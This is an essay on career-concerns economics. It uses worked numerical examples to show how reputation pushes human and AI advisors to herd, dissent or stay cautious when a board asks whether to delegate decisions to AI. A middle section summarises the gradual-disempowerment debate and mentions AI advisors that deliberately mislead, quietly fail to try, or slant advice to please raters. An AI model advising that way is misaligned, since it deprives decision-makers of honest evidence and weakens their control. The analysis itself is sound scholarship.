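# Whether Reputation Pushes Advisors to Follow the Consensus, Defy It or Give Honest Advice

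## What an advisor with a reputation to protect is trying to do

Career concerns are the incentives people have when they care how their current conduct will affect their reputation, and therefore their future work. Economists first studied them in managers, whose future pay depends on what employers infer from their current results, and later in people who sell their judgement, such as stock analysts and economic forecasters. An advisor with career concerns wants to look well informed. This can encourage honest advice, since being right is a good way to look well informed, but it can also lead the advisor to repeat what everyone else recommends or to contradict them to get noticed. Which of these happens depends on who judges the advice and what they can check. The question now applies to AI systems as well as people, because companies and governments consult both.

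A company's board might have to decide whether to let AI systems make more of its decisions, such as setting prices and approving loans. It asks its head of technology, an outside consultant and two AI systems from different developers. None of these advisors knows which option is better, but each has some private evidence, which economists call a signal. The consultant, for instance, may have watched a similar project fail at another client. The board makes the decision and, as the evaluator, also judges which advisors are worth asking again. In other cases the evaluator could be an employer, a market or a grader of AI answers.

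Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first circulated in 1982, introduced the standard model of career concerns. At the start, nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager. Employers learn about the manager's ability by watching results. No contract ties pay to performance, but each period's wage depends on the output employers expect, which depends on their current estimate of ability. A good result today therefore raises later wages, an arrangement Holmström called an implicit contract.

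In the simplest version, output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total. They subtract the effort they expect, treat the remainder as a noisy reading of ability, and move their estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (output − expected effort)

The weight w is larger when employers knew little about the manager beforehand and when luck matters little. Each extra unit of effort raises employers' estimate of the manager's ability by w, so the manager works harder than this period's wage alone would justify. Employers expect the extra effort, so it doesn't mislead them. The manager still has to make it, because slacking would look like low ability.

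An advisor chooses what to recommend after seeing a signal that no one else has seen. The pressure to protect a reputation is strongest for a newcomer with a short record, who has more at stake in one recommendation than a veteran whom the board has watched for twenty years. Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy, in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, add that the incentive is stronger the further workers are from retirement, because a changed reputation can affect more of their career. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm, depending on how closely the things that raise a person's market value match the things that earn the firm money.

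### One update, worked through

Suppose half of all advisors are able, meaning their signals point to the better option 80% of the time. The other advisors' signals are right only 50% of the time. Advisors do not know which group they are in. An advisor's reputation is the board's current probability that the advisor is able, so everyone starts at 0.50. The board assumes the advice is truthful and later learns which option was better.

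Of 100 such advisors, the 50 able ones give 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the other 50 give 25 of each. Able advisors therefore give 40 of the 65 right answers and 10 of the 35 wrong ones. Being right raises an advisor's reputation to 40/65, or 0.615, and being wrong lowers it to 10/35, or 0.286.

The fall is nearly twice the rise because wrong answers are rarer and therefore more informative to the board. An advisor who is right once and wrong once ends at 0.390, well below the starting 0.50. But the average after one answer is still 0.50, because the advisor has a 65% chance of moving to 0.615 and a 35% chance of moving to 0.286. Answering the board's question is therefore a fair bet on the advisor's reputation, and the advisor can influence that bet only by choosing what to recommend.

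Let p be the advisor's own probability that the option it recommends is the better one. Its expected reputation is 0.286 + 0.330p, which rises with p. An advisor whose signal favours holding back, and who gives that option a 65% chance of being better, expects a reputation of 0.50 from recommending it and 0.40 from recommending delegation. So in the simplest case, an advisor who wants to look able does best by being honest, even without a contract or a code of ethics.

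That result assumes that the board learns how each option would have turned out, whichever one it picks. It also assumes that the board judges each advisor as right or wrong, regardless of what the others recommended, and has no preference between the options before it asks for advice. Real boards fairly often fail to meet each of these conditions. For example, a board that decides not to delegate may never find out how delegating would have gone.

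John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that being right can hurt an advisor's reputation more than being wrong if evaluators also consider whether the advisor agreed with others. In the worked update, by contrast, being right is always better. Keynes was writing about long-term investors who answer to a committee, a board or a bank. They look eccentric and rash to average opinion. Success only confirms the impression of rashness, and they receive little mercy if they fail in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely. He wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." He offered this as worldly wisdom, without a model or data. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein supplied a formal model in 1990.

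### Other reasons advisors agree or disagree

Reputational herding is repeating the consensus against one's own evidence because dissent would hurt one's reputation. It can look exactly like an informational cascade, in which people copy others because the others' choices are good evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates a cascade with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred diners arrive one by one, each with an equally reliable private tip, and everyone knows beforehand that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second diner's tip cancels out the first diner's choice, which leaves only A's slight initial edge, so she picks A too. She would have picked A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same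 problem she did. All hundred diners end up in A, though none of them cares what the others think of them.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives formulas for how often such copying goes wrong, and they fit the board's case. Suppose advisors speak in turn. Each has a signal that is right 65% of the time (the average in the example above), wants only to name the better option, and tosses a coin when the evidence is even. If the first two both recommend delegating, the third will do so whatever its own signal shows, and so will everyone after, which is called a cascade. By the tenth advisor, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1%. A long line of advisors settles on the better option about 69% of the time, barely better than asking one advisor. If eleven advisors instead wrote down their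 signals before hearing anyone else, the majority would be right about 85% of the time.

Banerjee himself distinguished the two explanations by noting that people in his model keep the full return from their own choices, whereas people in Scharfstein and Stein's are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, a later review by Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), also lists reputational interactions separately from cascades.

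The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Banerjee found that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice, and a board can do much the same by collecting advice in sealed envelopes. Bikhchandani and his co-authors stressed that cascades rest on very few signals, so a little new public evidence can reverse them. Sealed envelopes help less when an advisor fears looking foolish, because such an advisor can often guess what the others have written and will write the same thing.

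A financial interest in one option is a separate motive from reputation. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of the theory, separates experts who care which action the client takes from experts who care how an evaluator rates them. A consultant who sells AI deployments is in the first group. In the standard model of that group, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, an expert whose preferred action always differs from the client's never reveals everything. At best the client learns roughly where the truth lies, and less precisely the further apart their interests are. A rough way to tell the two motives apart is to imagine the consensus reversed. The consultant would still recommend AI deployments, while an advisor who was herding would change sides.

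Prizes for the single best performer can reward advisors for defying a consensus they agree with. Suppose ten advisors compete for a prize that those who turn out right will share, and nine of them are sure to recommend delegating. The tenth also thinks delegating is better, with probability 65%. Joining the others gives it a 65% chance of a tenth of the prize, worth 0.065 of the whole. Recommending against its own belief gives it a 35% chance of the whole prize, worth 0.35. The reputational update above would have favoured the honest answer, 0.50 to 0.40. Other contests reward following the consensus. Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice, so entrants do best by guessing what others will choose.

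### Why the question arises for AI advice

An AI advisor's honesty matters a good deal when it advises people on how much power to give AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, human influence over those systems may gradually weaken.

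Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in 2025. He argued that if developers can make an AI system that faithfully serves the particular person it works for, people would ask such systems where a proposed arrangement was heading. If the answer was total human disempowerment, they would choose something else. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, so self-interest should be enough to make them ask. Greenblatt acknowledged that problems needing coordination between many parties might be harder to solve this way, and he worried about some humans using AI to seize power from others. But he did not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for any advice before their own organisations had deceived them.

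Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, answered that this credits individuals with more control than they have even today, since chief executives and prime ministers act as their institutions require at least as much as they direct them. He asked who the "we" doing the asking would be, and doubted that anyone was seriously trying to build AI aligned to single individuals. He also imagined an AI advisor that politely confirms the danger but declines to help with the drastic government reform that would avert it, because its overseers would not permit that. In a later essay he granted that personal AI representatives would help a little, but expected corporations and states to run stronger ones.

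David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, emphasised competition. He argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for humans to think will lose to one that does not, and leaders who hold back will struggle to stay in charge. Greenblatt replied that he had claimed only that people would ask for advice, which is compatible with letting AI run things, and that an AI that serves its owners could compete just as hard while leaving them the final say. They disagree about whether keeping AI aligned requires a one-time sacrifice or a continuing one. Krueger thinks a continuing sacrifice would favour the reckless indefinitely.

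Greenblatt's argument depends on the advice being good as well as requested, and he made an exception for AI systems that deliberately mislead or quietly fail to try. Career concerns can also distort advice when the advisor has no hidden aim, because the advisor may recommend whatever tends to make an advisor look competent. Training and user ratings may give an AI system an incentive similar to the one a career gives a consultant.

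The board therefore has to distinguish three results. In honest caution, an advisor recommends holding back because their evidence supports it, and would have backed delegation on the opposite evidence. In a shared aggressive consensus, all the advisors urge delegation, including some whose own evidence is against it. In attention-seeking boldness, an advisor moves further from the others than their evidence warrants, in either direction; among enthusiasts, this might mean giving an alarming warning. The board can rarely tell which of these it is seeing from one recommendation, since an advisor who recommends holding back may be giving honest advice or choosing advice that nobody will ever be able to prove wrong.

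The checks that can separate them run in this order:

1. Does the evaluator judge the advisor partly by whether others gave the same advice?
2. Which of the options would leave a visible success or failure behind it?
3. Does the advisor gain by standing out, for instance because only the top performer wins business?
4. Does the advisor's past record sit closer to the consensus, or further from it, than its evidence justified?
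5. If the advisor is an AI system, what in its training or use plays the part of a reputation?
6. Do the AI systems the board consults agree with one another, and do they make the same mistakes?
7. What change in how the board scores or pays for advice would make honest caution worth an advisor's while?

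## When advisors copy the consensus

An evaluator that is fairly sure of the answer before it asks can push its advisors towards the consensus, even if it never compares them with one another. In the update above, the board initially favoured neither delegating nor holding back, and advisors did best by being honest. Suppose instead that the board, its advisors and most of the industry already think delegation is probably better, a shared starting belief that economists call the prior. An advisor with contrary evidence will report it only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior. We should therefore compare the evidence with the prior before asking whether the board gives credit for agreement.

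### Weighing the evidence against the prior

Able advisors again receive correct signals 80% of the time, and the average across all advisors is 65%. The prior probability that delegating is the right choice is now 0.70, but the consultant's signal favours holding back.

Out of 100 such decisions, delegating is better in 70, and the consultant's signal wrongly favours holding back in 24.5 of those. Holding back is better in the other 30, and the signal correctly favours it in 19.5. So when the signal favours holding back, delegating is still better in 24.5 out of 44 cases (0.557). The consultant is then less confident in delegating than the board is, but still thinks it is more likely to be right. If the board takes advice at face value, the consultant expects a reputation of 0.469 from recommending delegation and 0.432 from recommending against it, so it recommends delegation, just as it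 would if the signal had favoured delegating.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives the general rule for this two-option case. The title is the paper's name for models in which advice takes no effort or money to give and the advisor cares only about seeming well informed. Truthful advice is possible as long as neither option's prior probability of being right is above the average accuracy of a signal. With signals that are right 65% of the time, the prior for delegating must lie between 0.35 and 0.65. At exactly 0.65, a contrary signal cancels the prior and leaves the advisor undecided.

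Outside that range, the board learns nothing from the advice. All 100 advisors recommend delegation whatever they have seen, and 50 of them are able. Either every advisor was right or every advisor was wrong, so the outcome doesn't help the board tell which 50 are able. Every reputation stays at 0.50, because the board can judge ability only from advice that depends on the evidence.

An advisor still risks its reputation by giving honest advice that contradicts the consensus, even though nobody's reputation changes while everyone copies the consensus. A board that hears a lone dissenter will probably assume that the dissenter has contrary evidence, and will judge the dissenter by the outcome. The dissenter then expects a reputation of 0.432, compared with the 0.50 it would keep by copying the consensus.

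The consultant has not said anything false, since its evidence favours delegating. But the board can't distinguish a consultant who gives delegation a 56% chance from one who, with a favourable signal, gives it 81%, because both make the same recommendation.

An advisor with a better reputation can report honestly against a stronger consensus. After one right answer, the advisor in the earlier example has a reputation of 0.615, which implies that its signals are right about 68% of the time, so it can be honest at priors up to 0.68. After one wrong answer, its reputation is 0.286 and its signals are right about 59% of the time, so it starts to conform once the prior passes 0.59. A board that has nearly settled a question should therefore expect an advisor with a poor record to repeat the board's opinion.

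Even inside the range, honesty is possible but not guaranteed, because the model also has worse equilibria. In one, at a prior of 0.60, advisors with contrary evidence report it four times out of five and otherwise recommend delegation. Another always exists, in which the board ignores all advice and the advisors have no reason to make it informative.

### A second opinion that adds nothing

Suppose the prior probability that delegating is better is 0.60, which is inside the honest range. The consultant speaks first and recommends delegation. The board believes the recommendation, and the probability rises to 0.736.

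The head of technology has heard all this and has a signal that favours holding back. That signal is as reliable as the consultant's, so the two cancel and the head's belief returns to 0.60. The head expects a reputation of 0.484 after recommending delegation and 0.418 after not recommending it, and so repeats the consultant's advice.

That is the wrong advice if failure costs more than success brings in. Suppose the company gains 1 if delegation works, loses 2 if it fails, and neither gains nor loses by holding back. Given both signals, the expected result of delegating is

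0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

and the company should hold back. But the board has heard two recommendations to delegate. If it realises that the head of technology would have agreed with either signal, it stays at 0.736, expects a gain of about 0.2 and delegates. If it takes both recommendations at face value, it thinks delegating has a 0.838 chance of being better, and delegates more confidently. After a first recommendation to delegate, the head of technology has a contrary signal 43% of the time. In each of those cases an honest answer would have changed the decision.

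The mistake arises because the advisor's stakes differ from the company's. The advisor loses the same amount of reputation whether it wrongly recommends deploying or wrongly recommends holding back, but the company loses twice as much from a failed deployment as it gains from a successful one. A head of technology risking their own money would have held back.

The order of speaking matters too. If the consultant had first recommended that the board hold back, the probability for delegating would have fallen to 0.447. That is still inside the honest range, so the head of technology could still have honestly reported either signal. When the prior leans towards delegating, one recommendation in favour is enough to make later advisors withhold their doubts, but the next advisor can still report honestly after one recommendation against.

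### Sharing the blame

So far the board has judged each advisor as right or wrong, regardless of what anyone else recommended. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, dropped that assumption to explain why managers might imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. They argued that imitation can be rational for a manager who worries about the labour market's opinion, even though it is wasteful for society.

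Their model has two managers who face the same investment and, as in Holmström's model, nobody knows how able either manager is. An able manager receives an informative signal, and a less able one receives noise. The important assumption is that two able managers see the same signal, while noise differs from person to person. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of lecture slides on the model, describes able managers as observing parts of the same truth. One manager chooses first, and the other sees that choice before choosing. Everyone then learns whether the investment was good, and employers update their opinions of the managers using both choices and the result.

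Agreement is now evidence of ability even when the advice is wrong, because two able advisors always agree, while two who are guessing agree only half the time. If both advisors are wrong, they may both be able and have had the same bad luck, but if they disagree, at least one of them is not able.

The table shows how large the effect can be in the board's case. It gives the head of technology's reputation, which starts at 0.50, after each outcome when the board expects honest advice. All signals are independent in the first column of figures, as before, while able advisors see the same signal in the other two.

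| Head of technology's advice | Independent signals, able advisors 80% right | Shared signal, able advisors 80% right | Shared signal, able advisors 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the consultant | 0.615 | 0.649 | 0.621 |
| Wrong, with the consultant | 0.286 | 0.462 | 0.571 |
| Right, alone | 0.615 | 0.533 | 0.400 |
| Wrong, alone | 0.286 | 0.133 | 0.267 |

If able advisors share a signal that is right 80% of the time, the head of technology's reputation suffers very little from being wrong along with the consultant, but badly from being wrong alone. Keynes's remark that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally doesn't quite hold here, since being right alone (0.533) still beats being wrong together (0.462). It does hold for harder questions. If even able advisors are right only 60% of the time, failing with the consultant leaves a reputation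 of 0.571, while succeeding alone leaves 0.400. On these assumptions, failing together becomes better than succeeding alone when able advisors' accuracy falls below 75%. Able people then make so many mistakes that agreement is a better sign of ability than being right. How much to delegate to AI is plausibly a question of this kind.

Suppose the board initially believes each advisor has a 0.50 probability of being able, and able advisors are right 80% of the time. The consultant has recommended delegation, but the head of technology has a contrary signal and so thinks the two options are equally likely to be right. The head of technology agrees with the consultant because agreeing gives an expected reputation of 0.555, while dissenting gives 0.333.

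Once the board understands that the head of technology always agrees, it can no longer reward agreement as evidence of ability. The head's reputation then stays at 0.50 whether delegation works or not. But the head still has no reason to dissent, because the board would treat dissent as a sign of a contrary signal and lower its opinion of the head to 0.333 on average. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, write that conformity in the model keeps a manager's ability uncertain. They add that in a longer line of managers, everyone copies the first, so the group's choice depends on one person's signal.

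Bikhchandani and Sharma also discuss contracts that produce a similar result. A fund manager who is paid less for doing worse than a benchmark has a reason to move the portfolio towards that benchmark, apart from anything the manager learns by watching what others buy. A board would create the same incentive if it paid its consultant according to how the consultant's advice compared with a rival firm's.

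Advisors can all give the same advice without copying one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma call it spurious herding when people make the same choice because they face the same problem with the same information. For example, every fund may sell shares because interest rates have risen. Similarly, the board's advisors may all have read the same convincing trial of an AI pricing system. To call their agreement herding, the board would need reason to think that one of them would have advised differently without knowing what the others thought.

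### Herding without shared blame

Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result depended on the shared signal. They argued that if able managers' signals were independent, the second manager would have no reason to copy the first. In a 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this argument holds only in a special case.

The special case comes from Scharfstein and Stein's technical assumption that able managers see favourable signals exactly as often as other managers do, so a signal alone is no evidence of the ability of the manager who receives it. In the board's example, this happens only when the prior is exactly 0.50. At 0.70, able advisors would see favourable signals 62% of the time and the others 50%, so an advisor that received one could take it as a small sign of its own ability.

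With a prior of exactly 0.50 and independent signals, the consultant's recommendation to delegate raises the probability that delegating is right to 0.65. A contrary signal brings it back to 0.50 for the head of technology, who then expects a reputation of 0.45 from either recommendation and so has no reputation to gain by being dishonest. Scharfstein and Stein had found this tie, and their shared signal broke it in favour of copying. Ottaviani and Sørensen pointed out that almost anything else breaks it too. If the prior is 0.51, the contrary signal puts the probability back at 0.51, and the head of technology copies the consultant even without a shared signal. The prior cannot be exactly 0.50 for both advisors, because the first one's advice changes the belief that the second starts from.

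They also showed that the tie depends on there being only two possible signals. Suppose advisors sometimes receive a third, uninformative signal, and toss a coin when they do. The first recommendation is then slightly weaker evidence than a contrary signal, so a second advisor with contrary evidence thinks the first was probably wrong. The second advisor still prefers to copy, even at a prior of 0.50 and with independent signals. With only two possible signals, drawn independently, some advisor in a long enough line will herd whatever the prior.

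Other people's advice therefore changes which option an advisor thinks is better, and it can also change how the evaluator interprets the advisor's own recommendation. Only the second effect depends on able advisors having related signals. A board that scored advisors only on their own record would remove that effect, but the prior and the earlier advice would still discourage anyone with contrary evidence from disagreeing.

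Correlation makes herding worse, and in some settings, such as when advisors have a rough idea of their own ability, it determines whether they herd. Suppose the prior is 0.50, able advisors are right 80% of the time, and a consultant has already spoken. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, a head of technology with private grounds for confidence will be willing to contradict the consultant if it thinks it has at least a 55% chance of being able, provided signals are independent. If able advisors share a signal, the threshold rises to 67%. An advisor that is 60% sure of its ability would therefore contradict the consultant in the first case but not in the second. This is one reason to care whether AI models make the same mistakes, which a later section examines.

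The same comment also distinguishes reputational herding from the informational cascades described earlier. In the simple example, the two coincide when a success and a failure are equally large. With the board's stakes, a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, an advisor copies where someone investing their own money would not. The opposite can happen when the prior is 0.50, the gain is 1.5 and the loss is 1. Someone investing their own money who has seen another person invest, but has a contrary signal, still expects to gain 0.25 by investing, so they copy and their signal is lost. An advisor who cares only about reputation is indifferent and can report the signal honestly, so career concerns can sometimes reveal evidence that a stake in the outcome would hide.

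### Why advisors give a direction without a degree of confidence

Real advisors can say more than "delegate" or "hold back". The consultant could report a 62% chance that delegation is better, and the board might hope that this would reveal contrary evidence that a simple recommendation hides. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that fully honest reports of this kind are impossible in almost every model where evidence varies continuously and helps to reveal the advisor's ability.

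An example with the board's advisors shows why. The prior is 0.50, and evidence now varies in strength, so an advisor may believe delegation has anywhere from a 35% to a 65% chance of turning out better. Suppose the board takes stated percentages at face value, and the consultant privately believes 62%. If it says so, its reputation will rise to 0.597 if delegation turns out better and fall to 0.342 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.500. If it says 56% instead, its reputation will rise to 0.554 or fall to 0.432, for an average of 0.507. The milder claim is slightly better for its reputation on average, because a bold claim lowers its reputation more when wrong than it raises it when right.

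The board might try to correct for this by treating "56%" as if it meant 62%. But then saying "56%" is as risky as saying "62%" was, and the consultant will want to report an even lower number. No fixed correction works, because each one gives the advisor a new reason to distort the report.

In this example, advisors shade their reports towards the middle. When the prior strongly favours one side, every advisor wants to shift their report towards that side. Ottaviani and Sørensen found a similar effect in a model where experts forecast a quantity, such as next year's profits, and expectations centre on a particular figure. Experts want to shift their forecasts towards the expected figure because an extreme forecast is more likely to look like noise.

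They identified two exceptions, neither of which describes a company that is thinking about AI. In the first, an expert either knows the exact answer or knows nothing, as with a witness who may have seen a licence plate. Any number other than the one the witness has in mind has almost no chance of being correct, so the witness gains nothing by reporting a different one. In the second, nobody has any prior idea of the answer, so there is no expected value to move towards.

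How much information experts can convey depends on the model. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) fully solved one case with the continuous kind of evidence just described. They proved that at most two different messages can be informative, so experts can reveal which way their evidence points but not how strongly.

To see why a third message fails, suppose the board offers advisors three answers: "hold back", "probably delegate" for those who give delegation a 50% to 57.5% chance, and "definitely delegate" for those above 57.5%. The board takes each answer to mean the average estimate of the advisors who give it, about 54% for "probably" and 61% for "definitely". An advisor at exactly 57.5% expects a reputation of 0.503 from "probably" and 0.491 from "definitely", so they choose "probably", as do those just above 57.5%. This raises the cutoff, but an advisor at any new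 cutoff also prefers "probably", so the cutoff keeps rising until nobody says "definitely". The board then hears only "delegate" or "hold back", and cannot tell an advisor who is 51% sure from one who is 65% sure.

The limit of two messages depends on the particular mathematical form of the evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen constructed an example in which three messages are possible, by making extreme signals more common among the uninformed. The finding that advisors are not completely honest holds much more generally.

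Continuous evidence also makes the range of priors in which advice is useful far smaller than 0.35 to 0.65. In one example from *Professional advice*, the strongest possible evidence moves an advisor's belief from 50% to 75%, yet advice can be informative only if the prior is between about 0.493 and 0.507. If the prior is 0.52, an advisor with very weak evidence against delegating still thinks delegating is better and recommends it. Because "delegate" now includes advisors with some contrary evidence, it is a vaguer claim, and being wrong does less harm to an advisor's reputation. Advisors with somewhat stronger contrary evidence then start recommending it too, which makes it vaguer still, and eventually everyone says it. This could not happen in the two-signal case because no advisor had weak evidence.

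A range that narrow isn't a literal description of boards, because it depends on the assumptions that there is a limit to how strong anyone's evidence can be and that advisors know nothing about their own ability. If advisors know their ability perfectly, some informative advice is always possible. The same is true in a model where an expert predicts a quantity, everyone's expectations follow a bell curve, and the expert only has to say whether the result will be above or below the expected figure. This suggests that a board already 70% in favour of delegating would learn more by asking whether delegation will save more or less than budgeted, a question on which it has no settled opinion.

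### Why more advisors may not help

A board worried about one consultant's timidity might ask ten. *Professional advice* extends the model to experts who speak one after another, each hearing all the earlier advice. Their signals are independent, and the board judges each expert only on their own advice and the outcome. As long as experts speak informatively, the shared belief moves towards the truth and grows stronger. Once it is strong enough, no later expert can credibly report contrary evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that if each informative message carries at least some minimum amount of information, only a finite number of experts will say anything informative, so the board stops learning before the question is settled.

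Advice can stop being informative as early as the second expert. In a two-expert example, two states start out equally likely, and the first expert's recommendation raises the probability of the one it favors to 0.625. That is too high for the second expert's advice to be informative, so the second expert repeats the first one's recommendation.

In the milder two-signal example, the board starts with a probability of 0.60 that delegating is the better option. If the first advisor recommends delegating, the probability rises to 0.736 and learning ends immediately. If the first advisor recommends holding back, the next advisor can still speak honestly. A second recommendation to hold back lowers the probability to 0.303 and ends learning in favour of holding back, while a recommendation to delegate returns it to 0.60 and leaves the next advisor facing the original problem. On average only about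 two advisors reveal anything, so the hundredth recommendation adds no information, although a board that simply counted recommendations would find it very persuasive. If delegation is in fact the worse option, the advisors still end up unanimously in favour of it 45% of the time.

The advisors in these models want a higher reputation for its own sake, and equal gains in reputation are worth the same to them. In practice, a reputation for expertise usually matters because it affects a later choice, such as whom an employer promotes or which AI system a company deploys. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* shows that caring about one's reputation relative to other experts need not change the results when signals are independent, although a contest with a single winner might. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) finds that an evaluator who actively selects experts can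 remove the incentive to follow the consensus. If four advisors all stay at 0.50, a board has no basis for choosing between them, so an advisor who wants to be chosen may have to risk being wrong. It may take that risk whether or not its evidence supports doing so.

### Leaning towards the audience

An evaluator often has to judge an advisor before learning the outcome, or without ever learning it, and then has little to compare the advice with except its own beliefs. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models how this affects news organisations. A reader who is unsure of a newspaper's quality will reasonably think better of it when its reports match what the reader already believed, because accurate sources are more likely than inaccurate ones to report what is probably true. In the model, a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore slants its reports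 towards its readers' beliefs, even if its owner and editors have no political motive. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

The board's advisors also have a reason to follow the consensus. With a prior of 0.60, if advisors were honest, able ones would recommend delegation 56% of the time and the others 50%. If the board never learns which option was better, recommending delegation raises an advisor's reputation to 0.528 and recommending against it lowers it to 0.468. An advisor would therefore recommend delegation whatever their signal, even though 0.60 is well inside the range where advice can be honest when the board does learn which option was better.

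Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when the audience gets independent evidence of the truth. In the example, suppose the board has a fixed chance of learning which option was better. The more confident the board is beforehand, the higher that chance must be for an advisor with contrary evidence to do best by reporting it. The chance must be at least 31% at a prior of 0.55 and at least 63% at 0.60, and at 0.65 the board must be certain to find out.

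In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition between independently owned news outlets can also reduce bias, since a rival may expose a false report. They present several kinds of evidence from news markets that fit the model's predictions. Researchers later tested related models directly in laboratory experiments with people, which a later section describes. For the board, a second AI system from another developer could serve as the rival outlet, as long as it doesn't share the first system's mistakes.

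These thresholds assume that the board is equally likely to learn the truth whichever option it chooses, which is often untrue of delegation.

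## Which advice leaves a record of success or failure

A company that lets an AI system set its prices soon finds out how well the system does it, but if the company declines, it never sees the prices the system would have set. An advisor therefore risks a visible failure by recommending delegation, but may never be tested after recommending against it. In models of this situation, safe advice means the recommendation that produces no visible success or failure, which is not necessarily the less harmful one.

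### How sure an advisor must be to recommend a risk

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who sees private evidence and recommends either a safe or a risky option. The client always accepts safe advice, and is more likely to accept risky advice from an expert with a better reputation. If the client takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked and revises their opinion of the expert, but nobody learns anything from the safe option, so choosing it leaves the expert's reputation unchanged.

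Suppose a success would raise the expert's reputation by G and earn a bonus B, measured in the same units, while a failure would lower it by L. An expert who gives the risky option a probability p of succeeding expects to gain p(G + B) and to lose (1 − p)L if the client accepts it. The two are equal when

p = L / (G + B + L)

so the expert recommends the risky option only when at least that confident. With a gain of 0.10, a loss of 0.20 and no bonus, the bar is 0.20/0.30, or 0.667. An expert who thinks the risky option has a 60% chance of working will recommend the safe one. A bonus of 0.10 for success lowers the bar to 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. (Payment after a failure is a different remedy, which a later section covers.)

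The probability that the client accepts risky advice cancels out of the formula because a rejected recommendation leaves the expert no better or worse off. A board that adds an approval committee will therefore take fewer risks and learn more slowly which advisors are able, but in this model its advisors will make the same recommendations. Caring more about reputation does not change the bar either, unless there is a bonus. If both reputational stakes double and the bonus stays at 0.10, the bar rises from 0.50 to 0.571 because the bonus is now smaller relative to the stakes.

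Lukyanov and Vlasova treat the gain and the loss as given when they derive the bar, but both depend on what the client expects. In *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, Chen (2015) builds on an example of Holmström's to explain why this matters. When a manager picks a risky project, the market infers that the project looked promising to the manager. If the manager was only just persuaded to pick it, the market expects more of the project than the manager does, so the manager's reputation will fall on average.

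This effect can stop every advisor from recommending delegation. Suppose advisors' estimates of the chance that delegation will succeed are spread evenly between 35% and 65%, and everyone above 50% recommends it. The board expects those advisors to be right 57.5% of the time. Success raises their reputation from 0.50 to 0.565 and failure lowers it to 0.412, so an advisor needs to be 57.5% confident to break even. Advisors below that level stop recommending delegation. The board then expects the remaining advisors to be right 61% of the time, which raises the break-even confidence to 61%, and so on until nobody recommends delegation. A small bonus for success, worth 0.023 on the reputation scale, is enough to prevent this by keeping the break-even confidence at 50%. Chen's managers also care about the project's financial return, so they take too few risks but still take some.

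### When a good reputation makes advisors cautious

Lukyanov and Vlasova's main result is that the bar for recommending a risk can rise with an expert's reputation, making the most respected experts the most reluctant to recommend one. This happens if, as reputation improves, the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success plus any bonus.

The board's original advisors meet that condition. When an advisor's reputation is 0.50, a right answer raises it by 0.115 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.214, so the bar is 0.65. At 0.80, a right answer raises it by only 0.065 because the board already thinks so well of the advisor, but a wrong one still lowers it by 0.185, so the bar rises to 0.74.

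Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that failures are more visible for senior experts because clients follow their advice more often. But by Lukyanov and Vlasova's own formula, this cannot change the bar, because it makes successes more visible to the same degree.

One prediction is that senior experts will propose risky options less often than juniors and succeed more often when they do. This assumes that a given piece of evidence makes both equally confident. In the board's example, however, an advisor's signals are right 74% of the time at a reputation of 0.80, compared with 65% at 0.50. The advisor's confidence rises by exactly as much as the confidence needed to propose the risky option, so the senior advisor is no more cautious than the junior one.

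The condition can also fail. If one more success would secure an advisor a promotion, the gain from success might rise from 0.10 to 0.20 while the loss stays at 0.20, and the bar would fall from 0.667 to 0.50. Lukyanov and Vlasova give a similar counterexample, in which respected experts take more risks. They also sketch a two-period version in which little-known experts take risks early to build a record and become cautious once they have one. A board's most eminent advisor therefore isn't necessarily its most timid, and some studies of forecasters have found less herding among those with high reputations.

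### Advisors who know how good they are

The argument so far assumes that advisors know no more about their own ability than the board does. Chen shows that the result reverses if advisors privately know their ability. In Chen's model, a risky project's success depends on the manager's ability and on the project's quality, which only the manager can see. Able managers are more willing to take the risky project because they are more likely to make it work, so choosing the safe project looks like a lack of confidence.

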